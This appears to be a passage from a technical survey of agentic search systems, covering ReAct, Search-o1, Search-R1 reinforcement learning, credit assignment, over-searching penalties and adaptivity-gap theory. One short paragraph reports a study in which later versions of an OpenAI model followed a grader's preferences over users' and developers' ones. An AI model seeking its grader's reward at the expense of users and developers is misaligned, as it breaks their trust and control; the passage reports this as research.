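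Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand to find out why ReAct fell behind on HotpotQA. They sampled 50 right and 50 wrong answers each from ReAct and chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Among the correct answers, 14% of chain of thought's runs and 6% of ReAct's contained something invented. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain of thought's. The model often repeated the same thoughts and actions until it ran out of steps. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble finding a better query. Most of the remaining failures were right answers that did not match the reference word for word.

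The search tool was partly to blame, because a system that can read only the first five sentences of a page, plus any sentence that contains an exact phrase, will miss a lot. Yao and colleagues deliberately made the tool much weaker than the retrievers of the time so that the model would have to reason about what to look up.

These scores are outdated because PaLM-540B is a 2022 model and developers now train models to search, often by rewarding correct answers. The error analysis remains more useful than the scores because it separates failed searches from cases where the model handles the result badly, and both can happen in any such loop.

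### Searching in the middle of long reasoning

A reasoning model can lack knowledge it needs at any point in its long chain of thought. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Search-o1*, counted words expressing doubt in the output of one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on graduate-level science questions. "Perhaps" alone appeared more than 30 times per answer on average.

Search-o1 lets the model search at these points. It instructs the model to write a query between two special markers whenever it needs information. When the code detects the closing marker, it pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the result, and the model then continues reasoning. FLARE also searched when the model was unsure, but it relied on code to detect this instead of having the model request the search.

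The retrieved web pages were long and mostly irrelevant, and inserting them whole broke up the reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore added a condensing step. In a separate task, the code gives the same model the query, the pages and the reasoning so far. The model writes a short finding from the pages, and only this finding goes into the main reasoning.

On four sets of multi-hop questions, a single search that returned ten documents averaged 33.9% exact matches, compared with 41.8% for a search loop without the condensing step and 44.0% for Search-o1. On two sets of single-hop questions, the loop without condensing scored about the same as the single search (47.8% and 47.6%). These results fit the idea that a loop helps mainly when one search can't find everything needed.

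Raw documents lowered the model's score on programming problems. It solved 33.0% with no search, 26.8% with a search loop that used raw documents, and 33.0% with Search-o1, which condenses them. Condensing therefore removed the harm, but the model did no better than it had without search. On the main set of science questions, Search-o1 scored 63.6% and the loop without condensing scored 61.6%, a difference of only four questions out of 198.

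Condensing can also remove the detail that matters. If the page about Peter Hall is condensed to "the design architect was Peter Hall", the words "took over" never reach the main reasoning, and the model has much less reason to look for anyone else.

### Products that plan their research

Several companies now sell loops of this kind as research products, which produce a long report instead of a short answer. Google's developer documentation for one of them, *Gemini Deep Research agent* (updated April 2026), describes the process as plan, search, read, iterate and output. The product works on a request in the background, usually for less than 20 minutes, then returns a report with citations.

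Developers can turn on an option that makes the product return its research plan before it starts searching. The user can ask for changes, such as more on how Google's chips differ from competitors' and less on their history, and the product drafts a new plan. The product starts searching once the user approves the plan.

Google's product resembles a plan-then-execute system, but it plans in the same loop in which it searches, reads and reasons, so it can revise the plan as it works. If a search for the history of a chip turned up an unexpected competitor, the model could add a search about that competitor that nobody had approved.

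Google states that the agent "autonomously determines how much reading and searching is necessary", so Google can only estimate the cost. A typical task might take about 80 searches and cost $1 to $3. A more thorough version might use up to 160 searches and cost $3 to $7.

### Several searchers at once

Some systems run more than one loop. In a common arrangement, a lead model divides the work and gives each part to a separate searcher. Each searcher runs its own loop with its own history and sends back a short report. The lead model then combines the reports. Liu and colleagues describe systems with a manager, workers and a critic that checks the work.

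Dividing the work among several searchers suits a request to compare the founding dates of twenty architecture schools much better than it suits the opera house question, because twenty searchers could work at the same time. Each would read only the pages about its own school, which keeps the other nineteen out of its context.

Liu and colleagues list stability, efficient communication and trustworthiness among the difficulties of coordination. A searcher that misinterprets its part of the task may return a confidently worded report about the wrong school, and the lead model may have only that report to work from.

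Having several searchers does not by itself give a model more control. If the lead model decides how many searchers to start and what each should look for, it controls the division of work as well as the searches. But a designer could also write a fixed pipeline that always starts one searcher for news, one for academic papers and one for company filings, each running its own reason-and-act loop, and then merges the results.

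### What the harness still fixes

Even in a free-running loop, the designer settles a good deal before the question arrives.

The model can choose only among the actions that the harness offers. ReAct's model, for example, couldn't open pages outside Wikipedia. An earlier version of Google's documentation for its research product, *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, lists web search, reading web pages and running code as the default tools. A developer can limit the agent to web search or let it search the user's own files as well. The retriever also ranks the results before the model reads them, so the model doesn't control which results come back for the query it chooses.

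These systems all have a budget, but they measure it in different units. ReAct allowed seven steps on HotpotQA, WebGPT 100 actions, and Search-o1 32,768 tokens of output. Google's product has up to 60 minutes. A tight limit can determine the outcome. The opera house run above takes five steps, so a limit of seven would leave room for only two more mistakes.

The designer also decides what happens when a run reaches its limit. WebGPT went on to answer if it had quoted at least one passage. In Li and colleagues' tests, if a search run produced no final answer, the code substituted the answer the model had given without searching. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a product this could give users an answer from memory when they expected one from sources.

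Instructions influence the model's choices but don't determine them. Google advises developers to tell the agent how to handle missing data, for example by stating that a figure is unavailable instead of estimating it. Such an instruction affects when the model stops, because "not available" becomes an acceptable result. The model may still fail to follow the instruction, whereas it can't exceed a time limit that the harness enforces.

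A model can take in only a certain number of tokens at once, so the harness has to fit the history within that limit. Long runs strain this constraint more than any other.

### When the history gets too long

In the basic loop, the history grows with every step. If each step adds m tokens, the input at step n contains about n × m tokens, on top of the instructions and the question. The model also has to process that history again at every step, so over the whole run it takes in about

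m × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step and 80 steps, the last input holds 80,000 tokens and the total is about 3.2 million. Storing the results of earlier processing, known as caching, makes the repeated part cheaper but doesn't make the input any shorter.

Google estimates that a typical task with about 80 searches uses only 250,000 input tokens. Its product therefore probably sends several queries per step, keeps little of each result, or both.

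In a long input, a fact from the third search may also have little influence on the fortieth, even though it is still there. If an early thought wrongly names Peter Hall as the architect, that mistake stays in the input at every later step unless something removes it.

There are several ways to keep the history short:

- **Condense each result before adding it**, as Search-o1 does.
- **Replace the history with a summary.** WebGPT did this after every action. Other systems could wait until the context is nearly full.
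- **Remove what seems useless**, such as duplicate passages and pages that turned out to be about something else.
- **Give parts of the work to separate searchers**, so that the lead model receives their reports and not every page they read.
- **Move the history into outside storage** and fetch pieces of it when they are needed.

With any of these methods, the policy no longer works from the full history. Mishra and colleagues write it as a choice based on a working memory, M_t:

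a_t ~ π(a | M_t)

Whatever maintains M_t therefore has some influence over the next search. If the designer's code keeps only the ten latest results, the model can't return to the eleventh, however relevant it has become. If the model writes the summary itself, it has more control, but it has to predict what will matter later. At step 2 of the opera house run, a summary might reasonably leave out Utzon's graduation in 1942 because the question doesn't ask for it, but the model needs that date two steps later to rule out 2011.

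External storage keeps everything, but the system then has to search its own history. A poor query can miss the relevant note just as it can miss the relevant page, which is the problem the loop was meant to solve.

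## How models are trained to search

The first reason-and-act loops got their search behaviour from people. ReAct's model copied worked examples in its prompt, and WebGPT's model imitated human demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from handcrafted prompts to supervised fine-tuning and then to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

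Prompts adapt poorly to tasks that the designer didn't foresee. Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good searching, and the model mostly learns the strategies in those examples. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. *ReSearch* (2025), which appeared in March along with the better-known Search-R1, gave its model no examples of reasoning steps to imitate.

Reinforcement learning also works when a model sends written queries to a search engine. Lewis and colleagues could train their question encoder directly because small changes in its output smoothly changed the probability of the right answer. Written queries have no such smooth link to the answer, but reinforcement learning needs only a score for the finished run.

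### How Search-R1 works

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 14B). Each training run went as follows:

1. The model receives a question and brief instructions to reason, search if it lacks knowledge, and then answer. The instructions leave out any advice on how to search, so that the strategy comes from training.
2. When the model writes a query between two markers, the code searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages.
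3. The model continues until it answers or has used four actions. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the code inserts a correction and lets it try again.
4. The code compares the final answer with the reference answer. An exact match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
5. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward runs more probable.

Nothing in the reward depends on the searches themselves. Formally, training looks for the policy that maximises

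E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R))

Here x is a question, y is a full run, R is the search engine, r is the reward, and E is the average over questions and runs. The KL term measures how far the policy π_θ has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β, which Jin and colleagues set at 0.001, determines how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. Training therefore pushes the model to answer correctly as often as possible without moving too far from the starting model.

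To decide which runs to strengthen, training compares each reward with a baseline. One method, PPO, uses a second network to predict the reward. Another, GRPO, samples several runs on the same question and gives run i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of five runs on the opera house question correctly answer "1754" and the other three are wrong. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct run gets an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong run gets −0.82. Training makes the text in the correct runs more likely and the text in the wrong runs less likely. If all five runs are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO but was less stable and could collapse late in training.

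A run also contains retrieved passages, which the model didn't write. Training on them would adjust the model's tendency to produce Wikipedia's sentences, so Search-R1 leaves retrieved tokens out of the training loss. The passages still affect what the model writes next. Without this masking, the 7B model's average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

After training, the model's parameters stay fixed and it adapts only within a run. This matters for definitions that base agency on learning.

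### What the training gained

The table gives average exact-match scores over seven question sets, three mostly single-hop and four multi-hop. The Search-R1 figures are for models trained with PPO, using the better of two starting versions of each model.

| Model size | Single search, no further training | Search-R1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 27.0% | 32.5% | 5.5 |
| 7B | 30.4% | 43.1% | 12.7 |
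| 14B | 28.1% | 47.9% | 19.8 |

These gains combine the effects of training and repeated searching. With the 7B model, reinforcement learning without search reached only 27.6%. Search-o1's loop, which relies on prompting, reached 20.6%, well below the score for a single search. The same loop beat a single search in Li and colleagues' tests with a much larger model, so small models may need training before a loop helps them. Jin and colleagues' baselines don't include a single-search pipeline trained with the same reinforcement learning, which would have separated the two effects better.

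Training also made the model search more often. Asked where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born, a model trained to reason without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model looked up the fragrance, found Britney Spears, then looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It searched for McComb's location before answering, although it already had the city and state. Jin and colleagues interpret this last search as self-verification, but it could equally be a habit that the reward did not penalize.

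### Which search deserves the credit

A reward based on the final answer doesn't indicate which searches helped. If the model finds Utzon and then the academy's history page but wrongly answers 2011, the reward is 0, and training makes both good searches less likely along with the wrong answer. If in another run the model searches for something useless and then recalls the correct answer, 1754, from memory, training makes the useless search more likely.

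In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced Search-R1 with a 3B model. They examined the search text leading up to the first result that contained the answer and found that between 38% and 51% of it belonged to runs that went on to answer wrongly.

They also derived a formula for how much GRPO favours runs that find the evidence. With n runs on a question, the total advantage of those runs is

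n · p(1 − p) · Δ / σ

where p is the share of runs that found the evidence, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and Δ is how much more accurate those runs were than the others. Suppose three of five opera house runs find the academy's founding date and two of the three answer correctly. If one of the other two runs guesses right, Δ is 0.17 and the total is about +0.4. If both guess right, Δ is −0.33 and the total is −1. Training then penalises the runs that found the evidence, taken together, because memory happened to do better.

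This may explain a worrying result on Bamboogle, a set of multi-hop questions. Training raised exact-match accuracy there from 12% to 28%, but the share of correct answers with support in the retrieved text fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Averaged over all seven question sets, however, that share barely moved, from 75.0% to 76.9%. The measure is rough, since any passage containing the answer's words counts as support.

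### Rewarding each search

StepSearch gives the model a reward after every search as well as at the end. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, define the reward for search t as

r_t = G_t − P_t

For each document that a person would need to answer the question, the code records the closest match that any search has returned so far, measured by word overlap with rare words weighted more heavily. The gain G_t is the average improvement in those matches. The penalty P_t is the share of the retrieved documents that an earlier search had already returned.

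Suppose the opera house question needs two documents, Utzon's biography and the academy's history. The best match scores so far are 0.8 and 0.1. The next search raises the second to 0.7 and leaves the first unchanged, so the gain is (0 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.3. If one of the three documents it returned is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33, and the reward for that step is about −0.03 even though the search found the missing page. The final answer could still receive a reward.

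With a 3B model, StepSearch beat Search-R1 by 5.7 to 15.2 points on four sets of multi-hop questions. However, the two systems were trained on different questions, so the step rewards may not account for the whole difference. In a later comparison on seven sets, from the paper on SAAS (discussed below), StepSearch scored higher than Search-R1 with a 7B model (47.6% against 42.9%) but lower with a 3B model (38.7% against 41.2%).

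The method also requires the right documents to be identified in advance. Wang and colleagues started from a dataset that already broke questions into parts, then used GPT-4o to produce reference queries for each part. Identifying the right documents is much harder for open-ended research, where nobody has listed what a good answer needs. *STAMP* (2026) instead checks which of the documents cited in the model's answer support it, then credits the search or page view that first turned up each supporting document.

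*PiCA* (2026) raises a different objection, that many step rewards judge a search without considering what happened earlier in the run. It rewards steps according to an estimated probability of success, given everything in the run so far. StepSearch partly accounts for this history by recording earlier matches, but that record can't show whether the model understood what it found.

### Teaching a model to stop

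If searching sometimes helps and is never penalised, training on final answers will favour more of it. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) reports this effect. By step 50 of one training run, the model searched on nearly every question. The share of redundant searches continued to rise, reaching about half.

A fixed penalty for each search made the model stop making searches it needed, and training collapsed at around step 250. The right number of searches also changes as the model learns. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

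SAAS therefore tests what the current model needs. For each question, it samples four runs without search and four with it, then sets the penalty as follows:

- If at least two of the runs without search are right, every search costs 0.05.
- If none of them is right but at least one run with search is, only searches beyond the minimum cost 0.05 each. The minimum is the smallest number of searches in any correct run.
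- Otherwise, searches cost nothing.

The penalty applies only when the answer is fully correct, so a model can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer. If the shortest correct opera house run takes two searches, a correct run with five searches would earn a reward of 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 0.85. SAAS also turns on the penalty only after training for accuracy stops improving results. When Tang, Yang and colleagues applied it from the start, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

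They used two measures of over-searching. The first takes the questions that a model can answer without searching and counts how often it searches anyway. The second is the share of all searches that are redundant. These are the averages for the 7B model:

| System | Searched when no search was needed | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|
| SAAS | 45.9% | 6.3% |
| Search-R1 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| StepSearch | 99.9% | 24.3% |
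| HiPRAG, which also rewards individual steps | 100.0% | 19.5% |

Even SAAS searched on nearly half of the questions that didn't require it. The second measure also counts a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the retrieved documents, though a user who wants a source might find that search useful.

Compared with the same 7B model trained only for accuracy, SAAS cut the average number of searches from 2.94 to 0.97, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. The loss was larger on some multi-hop sets, such as HotpotQA, where accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. This tradeoff may suit a product that answers quick factual questions, but it's less attractive for research that depends on finding every link.

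### Retrievers for queries that a model writes

Search-R1 trained the model but not the retriever. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrievers built for single-pass systems fit search agents poorly. Designers typically train such retrievers on users' questions, whereas an agent writes narrower queries such as "Jørn Utzon education". The training also rewards passages that immediately help a model answer the user's question. But an intermediate query usually has no reference answer, and a relevant passage, such as the page about Peter Hall, can still send the search in the wrong direction.

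Agentic-R trains a retriever to favor relevant passages that lead a search agent to the right answer. For each query in a run, it collects 20 candidate passages. A larger model scores their relevance from 0 to 100, and the agent continues the run from each passage to test whether it leads to the right answer. The method ranks passages that lead to correct answers first and uses relevance to break ties. It then trains the retriever to prefer the top passage if that passage led to a correct answer and scored at least 60. The retriever receives both the user's original question and the agent's query.

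Better search results help the agent learn to write better queries, which provide better training data for the retriever. Liu, Ma and colleagues therefore alternated between training the agent and training the retriever. Two rounds of this helped, but a third did not.

With the agent trained alongside it, Agentic-R averaged 45.0% exact matches on seven question sets, compared with 41.8% for the best alternative retriever. The agent also needed about 10% fewer searches on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA than with that alternative. Training the two together may have given Agentic-R an advantage, but two agents trained elsewhere also gained about two points each. Two of the three retrievers built for single-pass systems did worse than E5, a general-purpose retriever, with all three agents. This supports the argument that a retriever's usefulness in a single-pass system doesn't reliably carry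 over to search agents.

### What else the reward may teach

Rewarding outcomes may also teach a model to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They taught the models that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, and found that later versions followed the grader's preferences more. They tested coding and honesty, not search, so their results don't show whether training a model to search has the same effect.

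## What choosing queries after seeing results can gain

Training can improve a model's queries, but the gain from choosing them after seeing earlier results ranges from zero to very large, depending on the question.

### Counting the queries

This simplified model is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose answering a question takes h hops. The first query needs only the words of the question. Each later query must name an entity found in the previous result, and before the search begins, that entity could be any of m candidates. Suppose also that a query with the right name always finds the right page.

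A searcher that reads each result before writing the next query needs h queries. One that fixes all its queries in advance has to cover every possibility, with one query for the first hop and m for each of the others. To be sure of the answer, it needs

1 + (h − 1)m

queries. The opera house question has three hops. With 200 plausible architects and 200 plausible schools, the adaptive searcher needs 3 queries and the fixed one needs 401: one about the building, one about each architect's education and one about each school's founding. Once all the results are in, the fixed searcher can follow the chain from the building to Utzon, the academy and 1754, and ignore the other 398. It doesn't need 200 × 200 queries, because the query about a school is the same whichever architect trained there.

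If the fixed searcher is also limited to three queries, it has to guess one architect and one school. With 200 equally likely architects and 200 equally likely schools, both guesses are right once in 40,000 tries. Looking at the results once would cut the 401 queries to 202, since the searcher could find Utzon first and then send one query about him along with all 200 about schools. Looking again before sending the queries about schools would cut the total to 3.

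The 401 searches can at least run at the same time, whereas the three have to run one after another. But the system also has to read the results, and irrelevant passages can make it miss the useful ones. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) measured this on the two- to four-hop questions in MuSiQue that one search could answer. Giving GPT-4o-mini ten passages instead of five raised the share of questions with all the needed passages from 62% to 88%, but raised accuracy only from 62% to 63%. When the model was given only the needed passages from those ten, its accuracy was 79%.

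Theorists study a close relative of this model called pointer chasing. Two parties each hold a list of n entries that point to positions in the other party's list. They must follow k pointers and report something about where they end up. If they take turns for k rounds, they need to exchange only about k log n bits. According to *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025), they need at least on the order of n/k bits with even one round fewer. For three pointers and lists of a million entries, that is about 60 bits compared with on the order of 300,000, ignoring constant factors.

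### What narrows the gap

Real retrievers can often find a later document without the name. For example, a search for the building can return the Pritzker biography. On MuSiQue, Kang and Li found that a single search returned every needed passage for 46% of two-hop questions, 7% of three-hop questions and 1% of four-hop questions. The simple model is therefore wrong about nearly half of the two-hop questions but close to right about longer chains.

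A designer can also do some of the linking before any question arrives, by building a graph that connects passages through the people and places they mention. The retriever then follows links from the entities in the question. Most of the graph methods that Kang and Li tested found the full chain for only 6% to 10% of three-hop questions. The best, LinearRAG, reached 28%, but it gave the model nearly five times as much text as an ordinary single search.

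The model's memory can narrow the gap much further, because it reduces m. For a three-hop question, the counts are:

| Candidates for each later hop | Queries fixed in advance | Queries chosen after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 401 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, the model already knows about Utzon and the academy, so it can write all three queries at the start. Models may often have this kind of prior knowledge on standard test questions. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model answered 36.7% of 3,869 such questions exactly right without any search, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the possibility that leading search agents also guess from memory and search mainly to confirm the guess, in which case they would gain little from choosing queries after seeing results.

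A wrong guess can also lead to a wrong answer. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the guitarist who performed on the *Top Gun* theme. Kang and Li describe a system that planned its searches in advance. It looked up the composer's label instead of first finding the guitarist, and named the wrong owner.

The adaptive count is also too low, because searches fail. If each search has a 0.8 chance of finding its page, all three succeed at the first attempt only about half the time. Retrying until each succeeds takes 3.75 searches on average, if every rewording has the same chance. On harder questions the number can be far higher. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced which searches supplied evidence for later ones. On 150 questions from BrowseComp, a set that requires long web searches, a typical run of the search agent MiroThinker made around 100 searches, but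 its longest chains of dependent steps were only about 26 steps long.

### Questions with independent parts

Sang and colleagues distinguish sequential constraints, which form a chain of hops, from parallel ones, which a searcher can check in any order. In one of their sequential examples, a searcher can identify a physical therapist only by going from a news article to the winner of an award and then to a study.

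Answering "Which is older, the University of Sydney or the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts?" takes two queries, one for each institution's founding date. Both can be written from the question alone, so an adaptive searcher needs as many queries as a fixed one. *ParallelSearch* (2025) trains a model to recognise such questions and send their queries together.

*Beyond Static Retrieval* (2025) found that repeated retrieval from a graph helped most on questions that depend on a connecting entity they don't name. On simple comparisons it helped little or not at all, and sometimes did slight harm by adding irrelevant material. Many real questions combine the two types. To compare the schools that trained the architects of two different buildings, a system needs six queries, but it can send them in three rounds of two.

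### A limit when outcomes are independent

The general theory of this gain began with a packing problem. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák studied items with known values whose sizes are learned only by packing them, in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (2008). They defined the adaptivity gap as the largest possible ratio of the best adaptive policy's average value to that of the best policy fixed in advance.

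In an example from Dean and colleagues, a knapsack has a capacity of 1 and each of three items is worth 1. Item 1 takes up 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chance, item 2 takes up 0.8, and item 3 takes up 0.4 or 0.9 with equal chance. The best fixed order, 1, 2, 3, averages 1.5 because item 2 fits only if item 1 turns out small. An adaptive policy that tries item 3 instead of item 2 when item 1 turns out large averages 1.75. Dean and colleagues proved that, in problems of this kind, the best adaptive policy averages at most 4 times as much as the best fixed order.

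Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, found the exact gap for a setting closer to search. A policy picks items from a list and learns each item's outcome only after picking it. The best adaptive policy can beat the best fixed selection by a factor of at most

e / (e − 1) ≈ 1.58

so a well-chosen fixed selection always achieves at least 63% of the adaptive value. The result holds under four conditions:

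- The outcomes are independent, so seeing one gives no information about another.
- Returns diminish: an item adds no more to a large collection than it would to a smaller part of it.
- Adding an item, or getting a better outcome from one, never lowers the total value.
- The restriction on what the policy may pick has a particular mathematical structure (a matroid). A simple cap on the number of picks qualifies.

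Their proof that the gap can get this large can be restated in terms of searches. Suppose a system wants 100 unrelated facts and can make 10,000 searches, each with a 1% chance of finding the fact it targets. The best fixed plan makes 100 searches per fact and finds each fact with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, for a total of about 63. An adaptive searcher moves on as soon as it finds a fact and uses the saved searches on the others, so it finds about 96. The ratio is about 1.5, and it approaches 1.58 as the problem grows.

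A multi-hop question breaks two of the conditions. Returns increase instead of diminishing, because the founding date of the academy is useless to a searcher until it finds Utzon's biography and learns that he trained there. The outcomes also aren't independent. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh illustrate this with an example that amounts to a two-hop lookup. Suppose one of 200 archives holds a document, a catalogue lists which one, and a searcher may consult only two sources. The best fixed plan is to open two archives, which works 1% of the time. An adaptive searcher reads the catalogue, opens the right archive and always succeeds. The ratio is 100, and it grows with the number of archives. The figure of 1.58 therefore applies to collecting many separate facts and is little help in estimating the gain when following a chain.

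When looking at results is slow or costly, a few looks may capture much of the benefit. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, cite the cost and delay of repeatedly prompting language models as one reason to study limited looks. They proved that, in a version of the packing problem where overfilling the knapsack forfeits everything, a single look can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of up to 1.69. Limiting looks does more harm in a chain of hops, since each hop after the first needs its own look.

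### Stopping on time

An adaptive loop can also use results to decide when to stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of questions need one round of searching, 20% need two and 10% need five. A loop that always stops after the last round needed averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.6 rounds per question.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Questions left without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
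| Always run five | 5 | 0% |
| Always run two | 2 | 10% |
| Stop once the evidence is sufficient | 1.6 | 0% |
| The same, but the check wrongly accepts insufficient evidence one time in ten | 1.5 | 5.4% |

Stopping on time takes less searching than always running two rounds, and it doesn't fail on the hard questions. Even the unreliable check in the last row takes less searching than two fixed rounds and fails on fewer hard questions.

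If each search has a price, the adaptivity gap has no upper limit. In another example from Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, every search has the same chance of finding a prize, and a second copy of the prize is worthless. If the chance is 0.1, the prize is worth 1 and the price of a search is about 0.095, the best fixed plan is to search once, for an average profit of about 0.005. A searcher that continues until it finds the prize makes about 0.052 on average, ten times as much. The ratio is even larger when the chance of success is smaller and the price is lowered to match.

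These calculations assume that every question has an answer to find. *RASER* (Li, Yan and Käfer, 2026) tested this with six answering models on multi-hop questions. Depending on the model, a single search produced the right answer for 24% to 53% of questions, more retrieval clearly helped with 14% to 38%, and nothing tried worked for another 14% to 27%. If a fifth of the questions in the table could not be answered and ran to the five-round limit, the average for stopping on time would rise from 1.6 to about 2.3 rounds, more than if every question ran for two.

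### Feedback without control

A system can have one of these gains without the other. Code that works through a prewritten list of queries and stops once it has enough evidence gains from stopping but not from choosing queries. In *BridgeRAG* (2026), a model reads the first passage and always writes exactly three queries to find the second, so it gains only from choosing queries.

Both gains come from feedback, and neither requires the model to control the next step. A plan with blanks, such as "Where did [answer 1] train?", already reduces 401 queries to 3, even though the model makes no decisions after the search begins. Designers have also found several ways to stop early:

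- *TASR* (2026) uses a one-line rule. The loop ends when the model gives the same answer two rounds running and a measure of its confidence exceeds a threshold.
- RASER's router is a small classifier that looks at six features of the first attempt, such as the length of the draft answer and how closely the passages matched the question. It used 41% to 49% of the tokens that always running the extra step would have taken.
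- Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, found that a separately trained stopping controller did better than fixed numbers of rounds, and also better than prompting a language model to decide.

Deciding when to stop searching remains an unsolved problem. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested a stopping policy for Search-R1 that reduced the number of searches and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points, but it concludes that "safe stopping is not established".

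DeFT-RAG gets both gains in a loop whose steps its designers scheduled. The code first searches with the user's question, and a small model trained for yes-or-no decisions checks whether the results are enough to answer it. If not, the language model writes one question about the next missing fact, the code searches for it and adds the answer to a table, and the small model checks whether the table is now sufficient. The loop runs for at most six steps. Kang and Li require a 0.7 probability that the results are sufficient to skip the loop, but only 0.5 to end it, because skipping it wrongly usually produces a wrong answer, while entering it needlessly only adds extra calls. The language model writes the queries but doesn't decide whether to search, where to search or when to stop.

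Model control therefore adds something only where the designer can't write the rule for the next step in advance. The rule "ask for the next missing fact" works for any chain of hops, provided each search returns what the chain needs. In the opera house run, however, the model rejected 2011 as the founding year because Utzon had graduated before then. A designer could write a rule to reject such dates, but only after thinking of that case. The next question might involve a school that changed its name, or two buildings with the same name. A designer could cover every such case by having the code ask the model what to do next, but that would hand control to the model.

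Unforeseen situations matter more in long runs. If the designer's rules have an independent 90% chance of covering the situation at each step, they cover every step in 73% of three-step runs but only 12% of twenty-step runs. Control over the next step should therefore help much more in open-ended research than in looking up a founding date. It helps only if the model chooses better than the designer's default, so a model that responds to a surprising result by repeating its last query gains nothing from it.

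## What direct comparisons have measured

Search agents and well-built fixed pipelines have produced answers of about the same quality on everyday questions. On questions written to require long searches, a single search misses most of the evidence, and how much of it a search loop recovers depends heavily on the model.

### One pipeline and one agent on four datasets

Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, built a pipeline and an agent and ran them on four public datasets:

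- Natural Questions has general questions, to answer from 2.7 million documents.
- FiQA has questions about finance, to answer from about 58,000 documents.
- FEVER has factual claims, to check against 5.4 million Wikipedia documents.
- CQADupStack-English has questions from a forum about English grammar. The task is to find earlier posts that asked the same thing.

The pipeline had the modules that designers commonly add to a single search. A router compared each query with stored examples to determine whether to search, GPT-4o rewrote the query as a hypothetical answer (the HyDE method), and a reranker reordered the 20 best results. The agent's only tool was a search of the same documents. After each search it could answer or search again with a different query, and it took at most three turns. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared the two stage by stage, so most of their figures measure a single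 stage rather than the final answer.

The first stage was deciding whether to search. They mixed genuine queries from each dataset with an equal number of off-topic ones that GPT-4o had written. A good system searches only for the genuine ones. Recall is the share of genuine queries for which the system searched, and precision is the share of its searches that were for genuine queries. F1 combines the two:

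F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | FiQA recall | FiQA F1 | FEVER recall | FEVER F1 | Grammar forum recall | Grammar forum F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Pipeline with router | 95.1 | 95.7 | 84.4 | 87.9 | 94.7 | 96.6 |
| Agent | 97.7 | 98.8 | 49.3 | 64.6 | 100 | 99.8 |

Natural Questions is missing because it covers every subject, so no query would be off-topic.

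The agent did slightly better than the router on finance and grammar but much worse on FEVER, where it ran no search for about half of the genuine claims. Solving the F1 formula for precision gives about 94%, so nearly all of the searches it did run were for genuine claims. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the low recall to searching when it should not have, but needless searches lower precision and don't affect recall.

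A likely reason is that many FEVER claims concern well-known facts, which the model may have judged from memory. The test counts this as an error even if the verdict was right, because the labels record whether a query belongs to the dataset, not whether the model needed help. The agent's instructions probably mattered too. For the grammar forum, they included a rule never to search for anything unrelated to English grammar, which is nearly the distinction being tested. For FEVER, they included no such rule, only a warning that the model's knowledge might be outdated.

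### Finding and ranking the right documents

The next two stages use a measure called NDCG@10, which depends on how many relevant documents are among the top ten results and how high they rank. It starts by adding up a value for each result:

DCG = Σ (2^l_i − 1) / log₂(1 + i)

Here i is the result's rank and l_i is its relevance label, which is 1 for a relevant document and 0 for an irrelevant one. A relevant document contributes 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. The NDCG is the total divided by the highest total possible for that query. If the academy's account of its founding were the only relevant document for a query, the score would be 1 if that page ranked first, 0.5 if it ranked third, and 0 if it ranked outside the top ten. The tables show scores multiplied by 100.

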